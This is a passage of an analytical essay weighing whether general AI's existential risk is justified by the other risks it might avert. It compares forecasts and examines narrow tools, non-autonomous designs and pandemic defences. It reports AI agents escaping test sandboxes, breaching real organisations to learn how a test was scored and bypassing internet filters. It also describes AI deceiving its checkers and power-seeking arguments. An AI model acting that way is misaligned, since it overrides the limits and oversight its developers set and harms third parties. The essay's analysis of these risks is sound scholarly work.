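| Other environmental damage | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Natural events such as asteroids | 0.01 | 0.0043 | – | – |
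| Other and unforeseen human-made risks | 5.3 | – | – | – |
| AI | 10 | 0.38 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything, including AI | 16.7 | 1 | 6 | 19 |

The experts' total comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It also reports that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other.

Only the figure for natural events is based on much of a track record. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Ord's inference that natural threats carry a risk of less than one in 2,000 per century. If the risk had been one in 100, humans would have had about a two in a billion chance of surviving this long. The bound is somewhat uncertain, because a risk of three in 2,000 would still have left a 5 per cent chance of survival.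 It also applies poorly to natural pandemics, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread.

Much of the risk in these estimates is not broken down by specific cause. More than half of Ord's non-AI risk is in the row for other and unforeseen dangers, which includes dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. The superforecasters estimated the total risk separately, and their figure is about twice the sum of their estimates for individual risks.

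The definition matters most for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5 per cent, fifty times his figure for a nuclear existential catastrophe.

### Deriving the bar

Let *R* be the existential risk from everything except AI over some period. Suppose general AI would remove a share *f* of that risk but carries a risk *a* of its own. Without general AI, humanity's chance of getting through the period is 1 − *R*. With it, humanity must survive both the AI and the remaining risk, so the chance is (1 − *a*)(1 − *R* + *fR*) if the two risks are independent.

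Combining the risks means multiplying the chances of surviving each one, because humanity can be destroyed only once. Shulman and Thornley combine risks of 10, 3 and 5 per cent this way and get 17 per cent, whereas adding them would give 18.

General AI lowers the total risk only if the second chance of survival is greater than the first. Rearranging gives the bar:

*a* < *fR* / (1 − *R* + *fR*)

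If *R* is 6 per cent and AI would remove nine-tenths of it, the bar is about 5.4 per cent. An AI with a 4 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe would reduce the total risk, and one with a 7 per cent chance would increase it.

If AI removed all the other risk, *f* would be 1 and the bar would equal *R*. So general AI can't lower total risk, however good its protection, if it is more dangerous than everything it protects against combined.

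This comparison with doing nothing tests only proportionality. To test necessity, *R* has to be the residual risk, the non-AI risk that remains after people have used the less risky alternatives. If vaccines, arms control and narrow tools first removed half of the 6 per cent at negligible risk, *R* would be 3 per cent and the bar would fall to about 2.7 per cent, so using the AI with a 4 per cent risk would raise the total risk.

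Both bars give equal weight to the risk AI imposes and the risk it removes. A strict lesser-evil standard would count each point of imposed risk five times, which would cut both bars to roughly a fifth of their size.

### What the published figures imply

The published figures for AI risk include the chance that nobody builds general AI, so they understate the risk of launching it. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord reached 10 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. A decision about whether to launch should use the 20 per cent figure, because it assumes that the AI is built.

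The tournament's organisers asked a similar question in a follow-up survey. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 6 per cent. Without that assumption, the same groups' medians had been 0.225 per cent and 2 per cent.

In the next table, *f* is 0.9 and all figures are percentages. Ord's non-AI risk combines the rows of his table. The other non-AI risks come from removing the AI figure from the total. This method is rough because the two figures are median answers to different questions and may reflect different people's views.

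| Source | Non-AI risk | AI risk as published | AI risk if built | Bar | Bar if alternatives remove half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 8.7 | 10 | 20 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Ord, named risks only | 3.6 | 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Experts | 3.1 | 3 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Superforecasters | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters, named risks only | 0.09 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2008 conference | 14.7 | 5 | – | 13.5 | 6.7 |

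On Ord's figures and the experts', general AI fails the test even when the alternative is doing nothing. The experts' published 3 per cent is close to the bar, but their 6 per cent is about twice the bar. The superforecasters' published figure is below the first bar and exceeds it only when corrected for whether anyone builds AI.

The 2008 survey gives the opposite result. Its 5 per cent for AI is below both bars, mainly because its participants gave such high estimates for the other risks. If they thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2100, their risk for a world that builds it would be about 10 per cent, which passes the first bar and fails the second. The survey is informal and 18 years old, so it deserves less weight than the tournament, but it shows that the formula's result for AI depends on the estimates used.

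Lowering the threshold from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity within five years also helps the case for AI. The superforecasters gave such a catastrophe a 9.05 per cent chance by 2100 from all causes and a 2.13 per cent chance from AI. The bar is then about 6.4 per cent, or 3.2 per cent if alternatives remove half the non-AI risk, and the published AI figure is below both. It would exceed both if it quadrupled on the assumption of AGI, roughly as the superforecasters' extinction figure did. The defence of AI is therefore stronger for very large disasters than for existential risk.

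The lower climate risk and higher nuclear risk that Ord reported in 2024 change the bar only slightly. Removing climate change from his table would lower the non-AI risk by 0.1 percentage points, and tripling nuclear risk would raise it by 0.2.

Engineered pandemics could matter much more. Some forecasters seem more worried about them than the superforecasters were. Shulman and Thornley calculate from 2025 forecasts on the website Metaculus that an engineered pathogen has a 7.6 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the superforecasters put the chance at 0.8 per cent. Doubling Ord's figure for engineered pandemics would raise his first bar from 7.9 to about 10.8 per cent, which is still well below 20 per cent.

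Natural events are too rare to justify much AI risk. Even if their risk is at its upper limit of one in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent, an AI built only to protect people from asteroids and volcanoes would have to pose a smaller risk than that.

### Counting AI's dangers on the wrong side

*R* should be the risk in a world without general AI, and none of these estimates measures exactly that. The superforecasters estimated the risk of nuclear war and pandemics in the world they expected, where AI might help attackers, defenders or both. Ord wrote in 2024 that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the dangerous abilities. If general AI helps someone make a pathogen they couldn't otherwise have made, the resulting pandemic should count as part of the risk from AI.

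Counting pandemics that only general AI would make possible as non-AI risk distorts the test twice, because it raises the bar and understates AI's own risk. Suppose non-AI risk seems to be 6 per cent and AI's own risk 4 per cent, so AI appears to pass the 5.4 per cent bar. If one point of the 6 comes from such pandemics, in the years before AI's protection is ready, the true non-AI risk is 5 per cent and the bar falls to 4.5 per cent. AI's own risk rises to about 5 per cent, so AI fails the test.

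Ord's table could lead to this mistake. His row for AI is labelled "unaligned artificial intelligence", and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether the row also covers people misusing AI that does what they want, or AI upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. If it doesn't, those dangers are either in another row or missing from the table, and the row's 10 per cent is too low for AI as a whole.

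The estimates could also be too low, which would strengthen the case for AI. A forecaster who expects AI to help prevent pandemics will estimate a lower pandemic risk than there would be in a world without AI. A single developer may also include in *R* the harm from AI that others will release anyway, but a government that could stop all the developers can't include it.

### Whether the protection would last

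A bar of 5.4 per cent covers one century. A defender of AI might call this unfair, because the launch happens once and the protection could last much longer.

Suppose the non-AI risk is 6 per cent in each of the next ten centuries, for a total 46 per cent chance of catastrophe. If AI cut that risk to 0.6 per cent in all ten centuries, it would lower the total as long as its own risk was below about 43 per cent. If it cut the risk only in the first century, its own risk would have to be below about 5.4 per cent, because the other nine centuries would be equally dangerous with or without it. The case for a very risky launch can therefore depend mostly on the assumption that the reduction lasts.

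In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions that assumption. He challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, starting from a simple model he credits to Ord. In the model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

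Suppose someone removes a share *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is therefore *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk *r*, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also makes it more likely that a later disaster will soon destroy what was saved. Removing all of this century's risk is thus worth no more than *v*, the value of one extra century.

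Thorstad argues that a much larger value requires the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Harris, who summarises the paper, lists three reasons people give for believing it. The first is that human wisdom will catch up with human power, but Thorstad thinks nobody has made this precise in a convincing way. The second is an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this the best of the three, but the model ties risk to consumption, while the worst dangers seem to come from new technology. More spending also might not be enough. The third is that people will settle other planets, but this would do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

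A commenter on the summary complained that Thorstad dealt with AGI only in a footnote, even though it is the main reason many people expect the perilous period to end. Another replied that it is unproven that an aligned AI would fix everything forever. The complaint is a fair criticism of the paper, but it doesn't help premise 3 much. Someone who defends general AI because it would end the time of perils has to show that it would keep risk low for centuries, rather than assume this when setting the bar.

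The superforecasters' answers suggest that they expected the danger to continue over time. Assuming AGI by 2070, they put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. The AI experts' figure rose only from 6 to 7 per cent, which is closer to what we would expect from one dangerous moment followed by safety.

Thorstad may be too pessimistic about how far people can reduce risk. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post of the same argument, noted that even a risk of 0.01 per cent per century would make surviving ten billion years practically impossible. The commenter found this absurd and thought the model's assumptions about how hard it is to reduce risk were too strong. But if people can get risk that low, they might also do it without general AI. The alternatives to AI need the same scrutiny, since treaties expire and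 governments stop paying for vaccine stockpiles.

### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not be guided by forecasts of extinction from AI. The range of estimates supports that view. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction in the next five years at from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Mandel points out that nothing in the past resembles AGI closely enough to provide a base rate, so people on both sides argue from loose analogies.

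The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. According to a reader of the institute's announcement, members of the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, but nobody in that exchange could say how much less.

Shulman and Thornley reply that estimates of catastrophe needn't be accurate to be useful, because it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. That reasoning works for their question of whether governments should spend more on prevention. It works less well for deciding whether to launch general AI, because the developer's case depends on AI's risk being low relative to the other risks, and both estimates are uncertain.

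A better reply is that the test depends mainly on the ratio of AI's risk to the other risks, because the bar is close to *fR* when the risks are small. Someone who exaggerates every danger tenfold will therefore reach nearly the same verdict as someone who doesn't. The tournament gives some reason to think people do err this way, since participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear and biological risks.

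The forecasters agree more closely on the ratio of AI risk to other risks than on the size of the risks. For a world that builds AI, Ord's estimate of AI risk is 20 times the superforecasters'. But his estimate of AI risk is 2.3 times his estimate of non-AI risk, and the ratio is 1.9 for the experts and 1.6 for the superforecasters. Mandel also finds that the superforecasters and the specialists both judged extinction from AI a little over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

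Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, but they agree only on the order. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as risky as nuclear war, and the superforecasters think it is five times as risky. For engineered pandemics and nuclear war, even the order differs. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. Part of the gap may be because Ord also counts existential catastrophes other than extinction, but estimates this far apart are little help in choosing between arms control to reduce nuclear risk and air filters to reduce pandemic risk.

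Errors that affect AI more than other risks are a bigger problem for the ratio argument. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, describes the "optimizer's curse": when people rank many poor estimates, the highest one is probably too high. AI tops most rankings of existential risk and is among the hardest risks to estimate, so its figure may be the most inflated. In titotal's simulation, the estimate for the top threat was more than 50,000 times too high in the median case, but titotal warns that the post is not a rigorous scientific article, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

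A flaw in the arguments that AI risk is high would also change the ratio. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes one of the main arguments behind the high figures, that AI systems with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity. If he is right, estimates of AI risk should come down, but not estimates of the risk from nuclear war.

To pass the first bar, AI's risk relative to the other risks would have to be lower than estimated by a factor of 1.8 for the superforecasters, 2.1 for the experts and 2.5 for Ord. Ord says his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 3, so AI might pass on any of the three estimates. If alternatives remove half the non-AI risk, the factors double to between 3.6 and about 5. An error that large is still possible, particularly if the optimizer's curse is strong.

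The published numbers don't prove that general AI would increase existential risk. But premise 3 is the claim that AI's protection is large enough to justify its danger, and anyone who makes that claim needs some estimate of both. Most of the published estimates count against premise 3 if they are reliable enough to use, and they can't support it if they aren't.

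## Whether narrow AI tools could do the work of general AI

Narrow AI tools might be one of the less risky ways to reduce existential risk, if developers could keep the useful abilities of general AI and leave out the properties that make it dangerous. To do that, they would have to know which properties those are.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

AI systems vary in capability, meaning how well they do their tasks, as well as in generality and autonomy. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do little else.

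Different harms depend on different properties. Shah and colleagues separate misuse, in which a person tells the AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. They also describe honest mistakes, such as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks, their fourth category, come from interactions among many people, organisations and systems.

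Taking away autonomy would help most with mistakes and misalignment. If the AI only advised the grid's operators, one of them might know about the faulty line. But a system that only answers questions can still be misaligned. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that are good enough to get past the people checking them. Less autonomy would do little to stop misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention and can carry out the plan. Grey and Segerie also point out that AI could cause mass unemployment or concentrate power in a few hands without any system misbehaving.

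The argument that AI could cause extinction relies heavily on autonomy, though. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst danger comes from agents with superhuman abilities. They argue that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and to gain power, because both would help it reach the goal. If Thorstad's objection to this argument is right, a version without autonomy has less of a safety advantage over an autonomous one.

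### Four proposals

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes replacing the single, all-purpose agent with a large collection of AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that produces a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is one example. Developing new services is another, so the collection could grow to cover nearly everything people wanted done without any part of it pursuing an open-ended goal. In a talk published by Effective Altruism (2018), Drexler said that agents would be useful products of such a system but not central to it.

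Drexler acknowledges that the services would bring many risks, such as empowering criminals, producing addictive products and making it easier to build the dangerous agents his proposal is meant to avoid. He also says researchers need to study how to stop agent-like behaviour emerging from the collection of services. The scheme is safe only while people keep the tasks bounded, and a service that can develop any other service would be very useful to someone who wanted to give AI unbounded tasks.

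Aguirre wants the law to stop anyone from combining high capability, generality and autonomy in one system. Governments would limit the computing power that developers could use to train and run AI, partly through controls built into the chips, which only a handful of companies make. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from liability. The essay's chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, allows systems with two of the properties if people manage them carefully. Any autonomous system would need a guarantee that states how likely it is to fail and gives a reason to believe that figure. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs, for instance that a person can always switch a system off, but programmers can currently prove only simple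 properties of short programs.

Aguirre thinks these tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, though he accepts that cures for diseases would take longer. He adds that almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until it could build AGI safely. On Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. The survivors could fairly be called "almost everyone", but not after a fifty-year wait. Aguirre also acknowledges that tools would leave some risks, and he answers "maybe" when asked whether people can manage such tools. A capable tool could replace the team of chemists that a poisoner now has to find and persuade, and others could be used for fraud or manipulation.

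Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have broad knowledge but only answer questions. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Suppose a company asks whether a new drug will damage the liver. An agent whose goal was to get the drug approved would have a reason to hide bad news, but a Scientist AI would have no goal that depended on the answer.

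Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. A forecast that a candidate will win might help the candidate win, and a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose fixing the training objective in advance, so that it doesn't depend on what happens after the system answers. They also propose asking for forecasts about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist.

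Scientist AI's designers suggest three uses for it: helping scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. In the second use, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a limit set by people. The designers also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it. But this is a research plan, so nobody knows how close a real system would get. An honest answer to a question about making a virus would still help a terrorist, and the third use would eventually bring back the danger of superintelligence.

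Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the most modest proposal, which is to rule out only the highest of five levels of autonomy. At the first level, a program displays what the AI model produces. At the second, the model chooses which part of a program to run; at the third, which tools to use; and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Developers control the code available to an agent at the first four levels, so they can limit what it does, for example by blocking contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can get around those limits in ways developers didn't foresee.

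Mitchell and colleagues would stop short of full autonomy. The agents they would still allow could make a chain of errors, or an outsider could hijack them to steal confidential information. They based their conclusion on a review of research, surveys and product descriptions, and on how autonomy affects 14 values such as safety and privacy. This method can show how harm might happen, but not how often. They also report no clear benefit from full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that agents may become more helpful and efficient as autonomy increases.

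None of the four proposals would restrict people to narrow tools. Even Scientist AI, which would limit autonomy the most, would be general. A developer therefore has to compare general, autonomous AI with these intermediate options as well as with tools like AlphaFold.

The next table adds a general AI without autonomy to the earlier worked comparison, in which the non-AI risk was 6 percentage points. All the figures are invented.

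| Option | Points averted | Points added | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective narrow measures | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| General AI without autonomy | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| General, autonomous AI | 5.4 | 5 | 5.6 |

If risk averted and risk added count equally, general AI without autonomy is worth its extra risk, because it averts 1.5 points more risk than the narrow measures and adds only 0.8 points more. Autonomy averts another 0.9 points but adds another 4. The most risk that general, autonomous AI could impose and still pass therefore falls from 2.6 points to 1.9.

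### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick with tools, partly for economic reasons. Drivers, for example, would rather reach their destination without having to drive than get good directions.

Keeping a person involved also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. If an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the AI takes six minutes and the check still takes an hour, removing the person makes the whole process eleven times faster. Eventually the person may not improve the result. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people and programs play as teams. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 the human partners' mistakes, some as simple as a misclick, increasingly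 decided games.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, predicts similar pressure across the economy. Tasks that still needed people would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Drexler disagrees about the most important decisions, arguing that competition gives people little reason to hand strategy over to AI.

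The economic argument, though, is about what people will choose, not how much benefit tools could provide. The time autonomy saves also varies widely. It may be decisive in high-speed trading, but if an AI designs a drug in a day and the trials take a year, a week of human review adds only about 2 per cent to the total time.

Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to learn from and how long to think. An agent can also decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool when acting is useless and better when acting helps. But this argument compares only their performance. Agents are dangerous because they can act, and an agent that has learned when acting is useful hasn't necessarily learned when acting is harmful.

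Many of the choices on Gwern's list are also internal, such as which part of an image to examine closely or which examples to study next. A system can make those choices without access to a bank account or a laboratory. Gwern's argument is stronger for skills that people can learn only by trying things out, such as controlling a complicated machine.

A tool might also recommend that its user put it in charge. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks an AI for the best plan, the AI itself is one of the available resources, so the best plan may involve giving it control. The user could refuse, but refusing gets harder if the plan is plainly better than the others.

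Developers may not be able to choose how much autonomy a general system has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs become more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some faulty tests. This is a serious objection to Scientist AI, whose safeguards nobody has tried on a system that powerful, but a much weaker one to AlphaFold, which can only output the shape of a protein.

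### What recent discoveries required

AlphaFold needs neither generality nor autonomy, because biologists decide which proteins to look at and what to do with its predictions. But predicting protein structure is unusually well suited to a narrow tool, because it has a definite right answer and many known examples to learn from.

General models have since produced results in fields where the problems are less uniform. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026. The results in mathematics include a proof about the equations that describe fluid flow, and hundreds of manuscripts produced in a single batch. In medicine, groups of AI agents proposed new uses for existing drugs and ran tournaments to pick the best ideas.

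The mathematics needed a system that could work for a long time without help, but the system didn't need to be able to act on the outside world. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In principle, a mathematician could run such a system on an isolated machine and read only the proofs that passed the check. The drug ideas needed even less autonomy, because people still have to test the drugs.

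An enzyme discovery the same year was more contentious. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic credited its Claude model with a part in the work. But according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, a general model served as a tool for specialists who already understood the problem well.

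The case for autonomy is stronger in software. Genewein and colleagues report that AI translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. In another project, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. This work involves running code repeatedly, and would be far slower if a person had to approve every attempt. The AI could still do it on an isolated copy of the software, with people deciding which repairs to install. Isolation would not prevent misuse, because a list of security flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

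These results are good evidence for generality and, in software, for some autonomy, but none of them clearly required an AI that was free to act in the outside world. Because they are all discoveries or pieces of writing, they are weak evidence about whether people could do without autonomous AI for work such as defending a computer network against an attack that unfolds in seconds.

People could also get much more out of existing AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year if current trends continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Some of the benefits that developers expect from more capable models might come from using today's models far more often, though the price would fall for attackers too.

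### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote their paper. METR investigated and found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported similar break-ins during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that in September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot.

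Neither a system that could only show text to a person nor the auction bot could have done any of this by itself, so the incidents support Aguirre's view that the danger comes from a combination of properties. They also weaken the case for letting capable agents act freely on an isolated copy of some software, since the isolation failed in each case.

The incidents don't show how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The damage was limited, and people found out and responded. But the agents in the first case had a trivial aim and still attacked a real company to pursue it. That is roughly the behaviour Bengio and colleagues warn about, on a small scale, so it is harder to argue that autonomy adds only a negligible risk.

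### Technological parsimony

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) propose a rule for British policing that they call technological parsimony. Under this rule, a police force should prefer a narrow tool if one could solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. If not, the force should document why, so that it adopts general AI out of need rather than convenience.

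People who favour narrow tools argue that these are easier to check. To build a system that decides whether two photographs show the same face, developers have to define a correct answer and measure how often the system gets it right. They can then see whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. When a general model summarises a case file, there is no single correct answer to measure it against. To be sure the summary was sound, an officer would have to read the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

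Relins and Birks judge a system by the model inside it. They count a product as general AI even if a company puts the general model behind an interface that offers only one function, and they count any longer process in which a general model performs even one step. Aguirre is more permissive about combining components, as long as people can monitor the whole. The stricter rule seems right for claims about safety, because a general model keeps its other abilities when a company hides them from the user. Under that rule, many products sold as narrow tools wouldn't count as the safer alternative.

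The rule has limits. Relins and Birks expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, and they acknowledge that narrow systems also have a poor record in criminal justice. They are concerned with unfair or mistaken decisions, not extinction. The word "viable" also leaves unclear how much worse a narrow tool can be before a police force may reject it, a question Lazar's definition of necessity was meant to settle.

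Even so, the duty to document each decision would be useful well beyond policing. Under such a duty, a developer who claimed that only general AI could protect humanity would have to consider each protective task separately. Spotting an unfamiliar virus in sewage samples, or a new missile silo in satellite photographs, is a bounded task with answers that people can check, so a narrow tool may well be enough. Advising a president during a nuclear crisis is neither bounded nor easy to check, but few people would want an autonomous system to do it.

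## Whether pandemic defence needs general AI

Preventing pandemics probably has the best-developed alternatives of all the jobs people propose for general AI. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022), published in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, sets out a plan for defending the world against engineered pandemics. None of the plan's main defences relies on general AI. Esvelt, a biologist who invented a way of spreading genetic changes through wild populations, thinks his own field could produce weapons as deadly as nuclear bombs.

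He wrote that scientists had not yet credibly identified any virus likely to cause a new pandemic. If they identified one and published its genome, he expected thousands of people would have the skill to make it. He proposed limits on the research that might identify such viruses, as well as the defences in this table.

| Defence | How it protects | Esvelt's cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted sequencing of sewage | Reveals a new pathogen while few people have it | Under $1 billion a year to cover every US port of entry |
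| Protective equipment | Keeps essential workers safe enough to supply food, water, power and healthcare | Under $300 per person |
| Germicidal light | Kills viruses and bacteria in indoor air and on surfaces | $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres |
| Screening of DNA orders | Stops suppliers sending dangerous genetic material to the wrong people | Nothing for governments, though companies pay for the checks |

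Esvelt also wanted governments to prepare to make vaccines quickly, but he did not think vaccines would reliably stop a deliberate attack.

### Protection against unknown pathogens

A respirator filter catches particles mainly because of their size, so it works even against a virus no one has seen before. Germicidal light and untargeted sequencing also work without anyone predicting the threat.

A defence can cover unfamiliar viruses without being intelligent. This matters for the necessity test because a defender of general AI can argue that narrow tools only deal with dangers people have foreseen, so defending against an unfamiliar virus requires a system that can think about anything.

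Such defences are also harder to evade. An attacker who knows which genetic sequence a test looks for might be able to change it, but a virus has to spread to cause a pandemic, and these defences make that harder. They also add very little risk of their own. Someone trying to make a virus might be able to use an AI that can design treatments, but not a respirator. On Lazar's definition of necessity, almost all the risk from general AI therefore counts as extra risk compared with these defences.

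No single defence works against every pathogen. Cleaner air would do nothing against a virus that spread like HIV, through sex and blood, but sequencing could still detect it, perhaps years before doctors noticed people falling ill.

### Finding an outbreak in sewage

Most laboratory tests look for one known pathogen. Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software can then pick out known pathogens, and also unknown fragments that are becoming exponentially more common, as they would if a new disease were spreading.

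Untargeted sequencing of wastewater was mostly a proposal when Esvelt wrote, but a US network called CASPER now does it on a modest scale. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. That is about 45 samples per site over two years, whereas Esvelt recommended daily sampling at major airports. The UK Health Security Agency has also announced its own wastewater project (UKHSA, 2025).

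SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that CASPER has already detected an engineered virus in sewage without anyone specifying that virus in advance. Software for spotting signs of genetic engineering found the virus, which was harmless and came from vaccine research near one of the sites. The detection shows that the method can find engineered material in real sewage, though not that the network would catch an outbreak in time. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, has an interest in the method's success.

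A proper national system might cost much less than Esvelt expected. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes spending up to $100 million a year in the United States. Of this, $44 million would pay for nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports. Simulations suggest the swabs would detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015 per cent of air travellers. Another $10 million would pay for sequencing waste from planes at six airports, which would detect a virus before it had infected 0.04 per cent of them.

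Those thresholds are uncertain because nobody can measure how much of an unknown virus will end up in a sample. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of wastewater sequencing by comparing how much of 11 known viruses was in sewage with how many people had them. A new virus that left less genetic material in sewage would go unnoticed for longer.

AI could improve the system. Grimm imagines one model picking a few hundred unusual fragments out of billions, and a second predicting the shapes of the proteins they encode. An AI agent would then investigate and pass anything alarming to a person. The two models are narrow tools. The agent would be more general, but would only need to analyse data, and a specialist could check its conclusions before anyone acted on them.

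Grimm thinks the immediate need is for data. A more intelligent AI can't find a virus in samples that nobody has sequenced. American health officials already collect thousands of suitable samples a week, but their funding only covers tests for particular pathogens.

### Respirators and cleaner air

In 2022, Esvelt wanted a battery-powered respirator that blows filtered air over the nose and mouth, is comfortable all day and still works if someone puts it on badly. No such respirator existed, though he thought it probably required no fundamental advances. If a virus killed most of the people it infected, many essential workers would stay at home unless they trusted their equipment. He estimated that the most essential workers make up about a tenth of the US population. AI might help with the design, but the main tasks are building the respirators, testing them on people and storing enough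 of them.

The evidence on cleaner air is more mixed. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength than the light in older germicidal lamps. It kills microbes but barely penetrates the skin or the surface of the eye, so it can be used while people are in the room. *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, published in Works in Progress, describes a test in a room-sized chamber in which it cut airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent. Ventilation would need to replace the air 184 times an hour to do as well, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least five times an hour for workplaces.

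Trials in care homes have been less impressive. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that put older-style ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four Australian homes, but not in bedrooms, and switched them on and off in alternating periods. Infections were about 9 per cent lower with the devices on, but the difference could have been due to chance. A later analysis of the trend over the whole trial found a statistically significant fall of 12.2 per cent. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it was poorly suited to detecting a smaller effect.

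A larger British trial of portable air filters found no benefit. But experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* calculated that the filters cleaned the air only once or twice an hour. One resident switched filters off to save electricity, and the trial's researchers counted a home as using them properly if they were on at least 20 per cent of the time.

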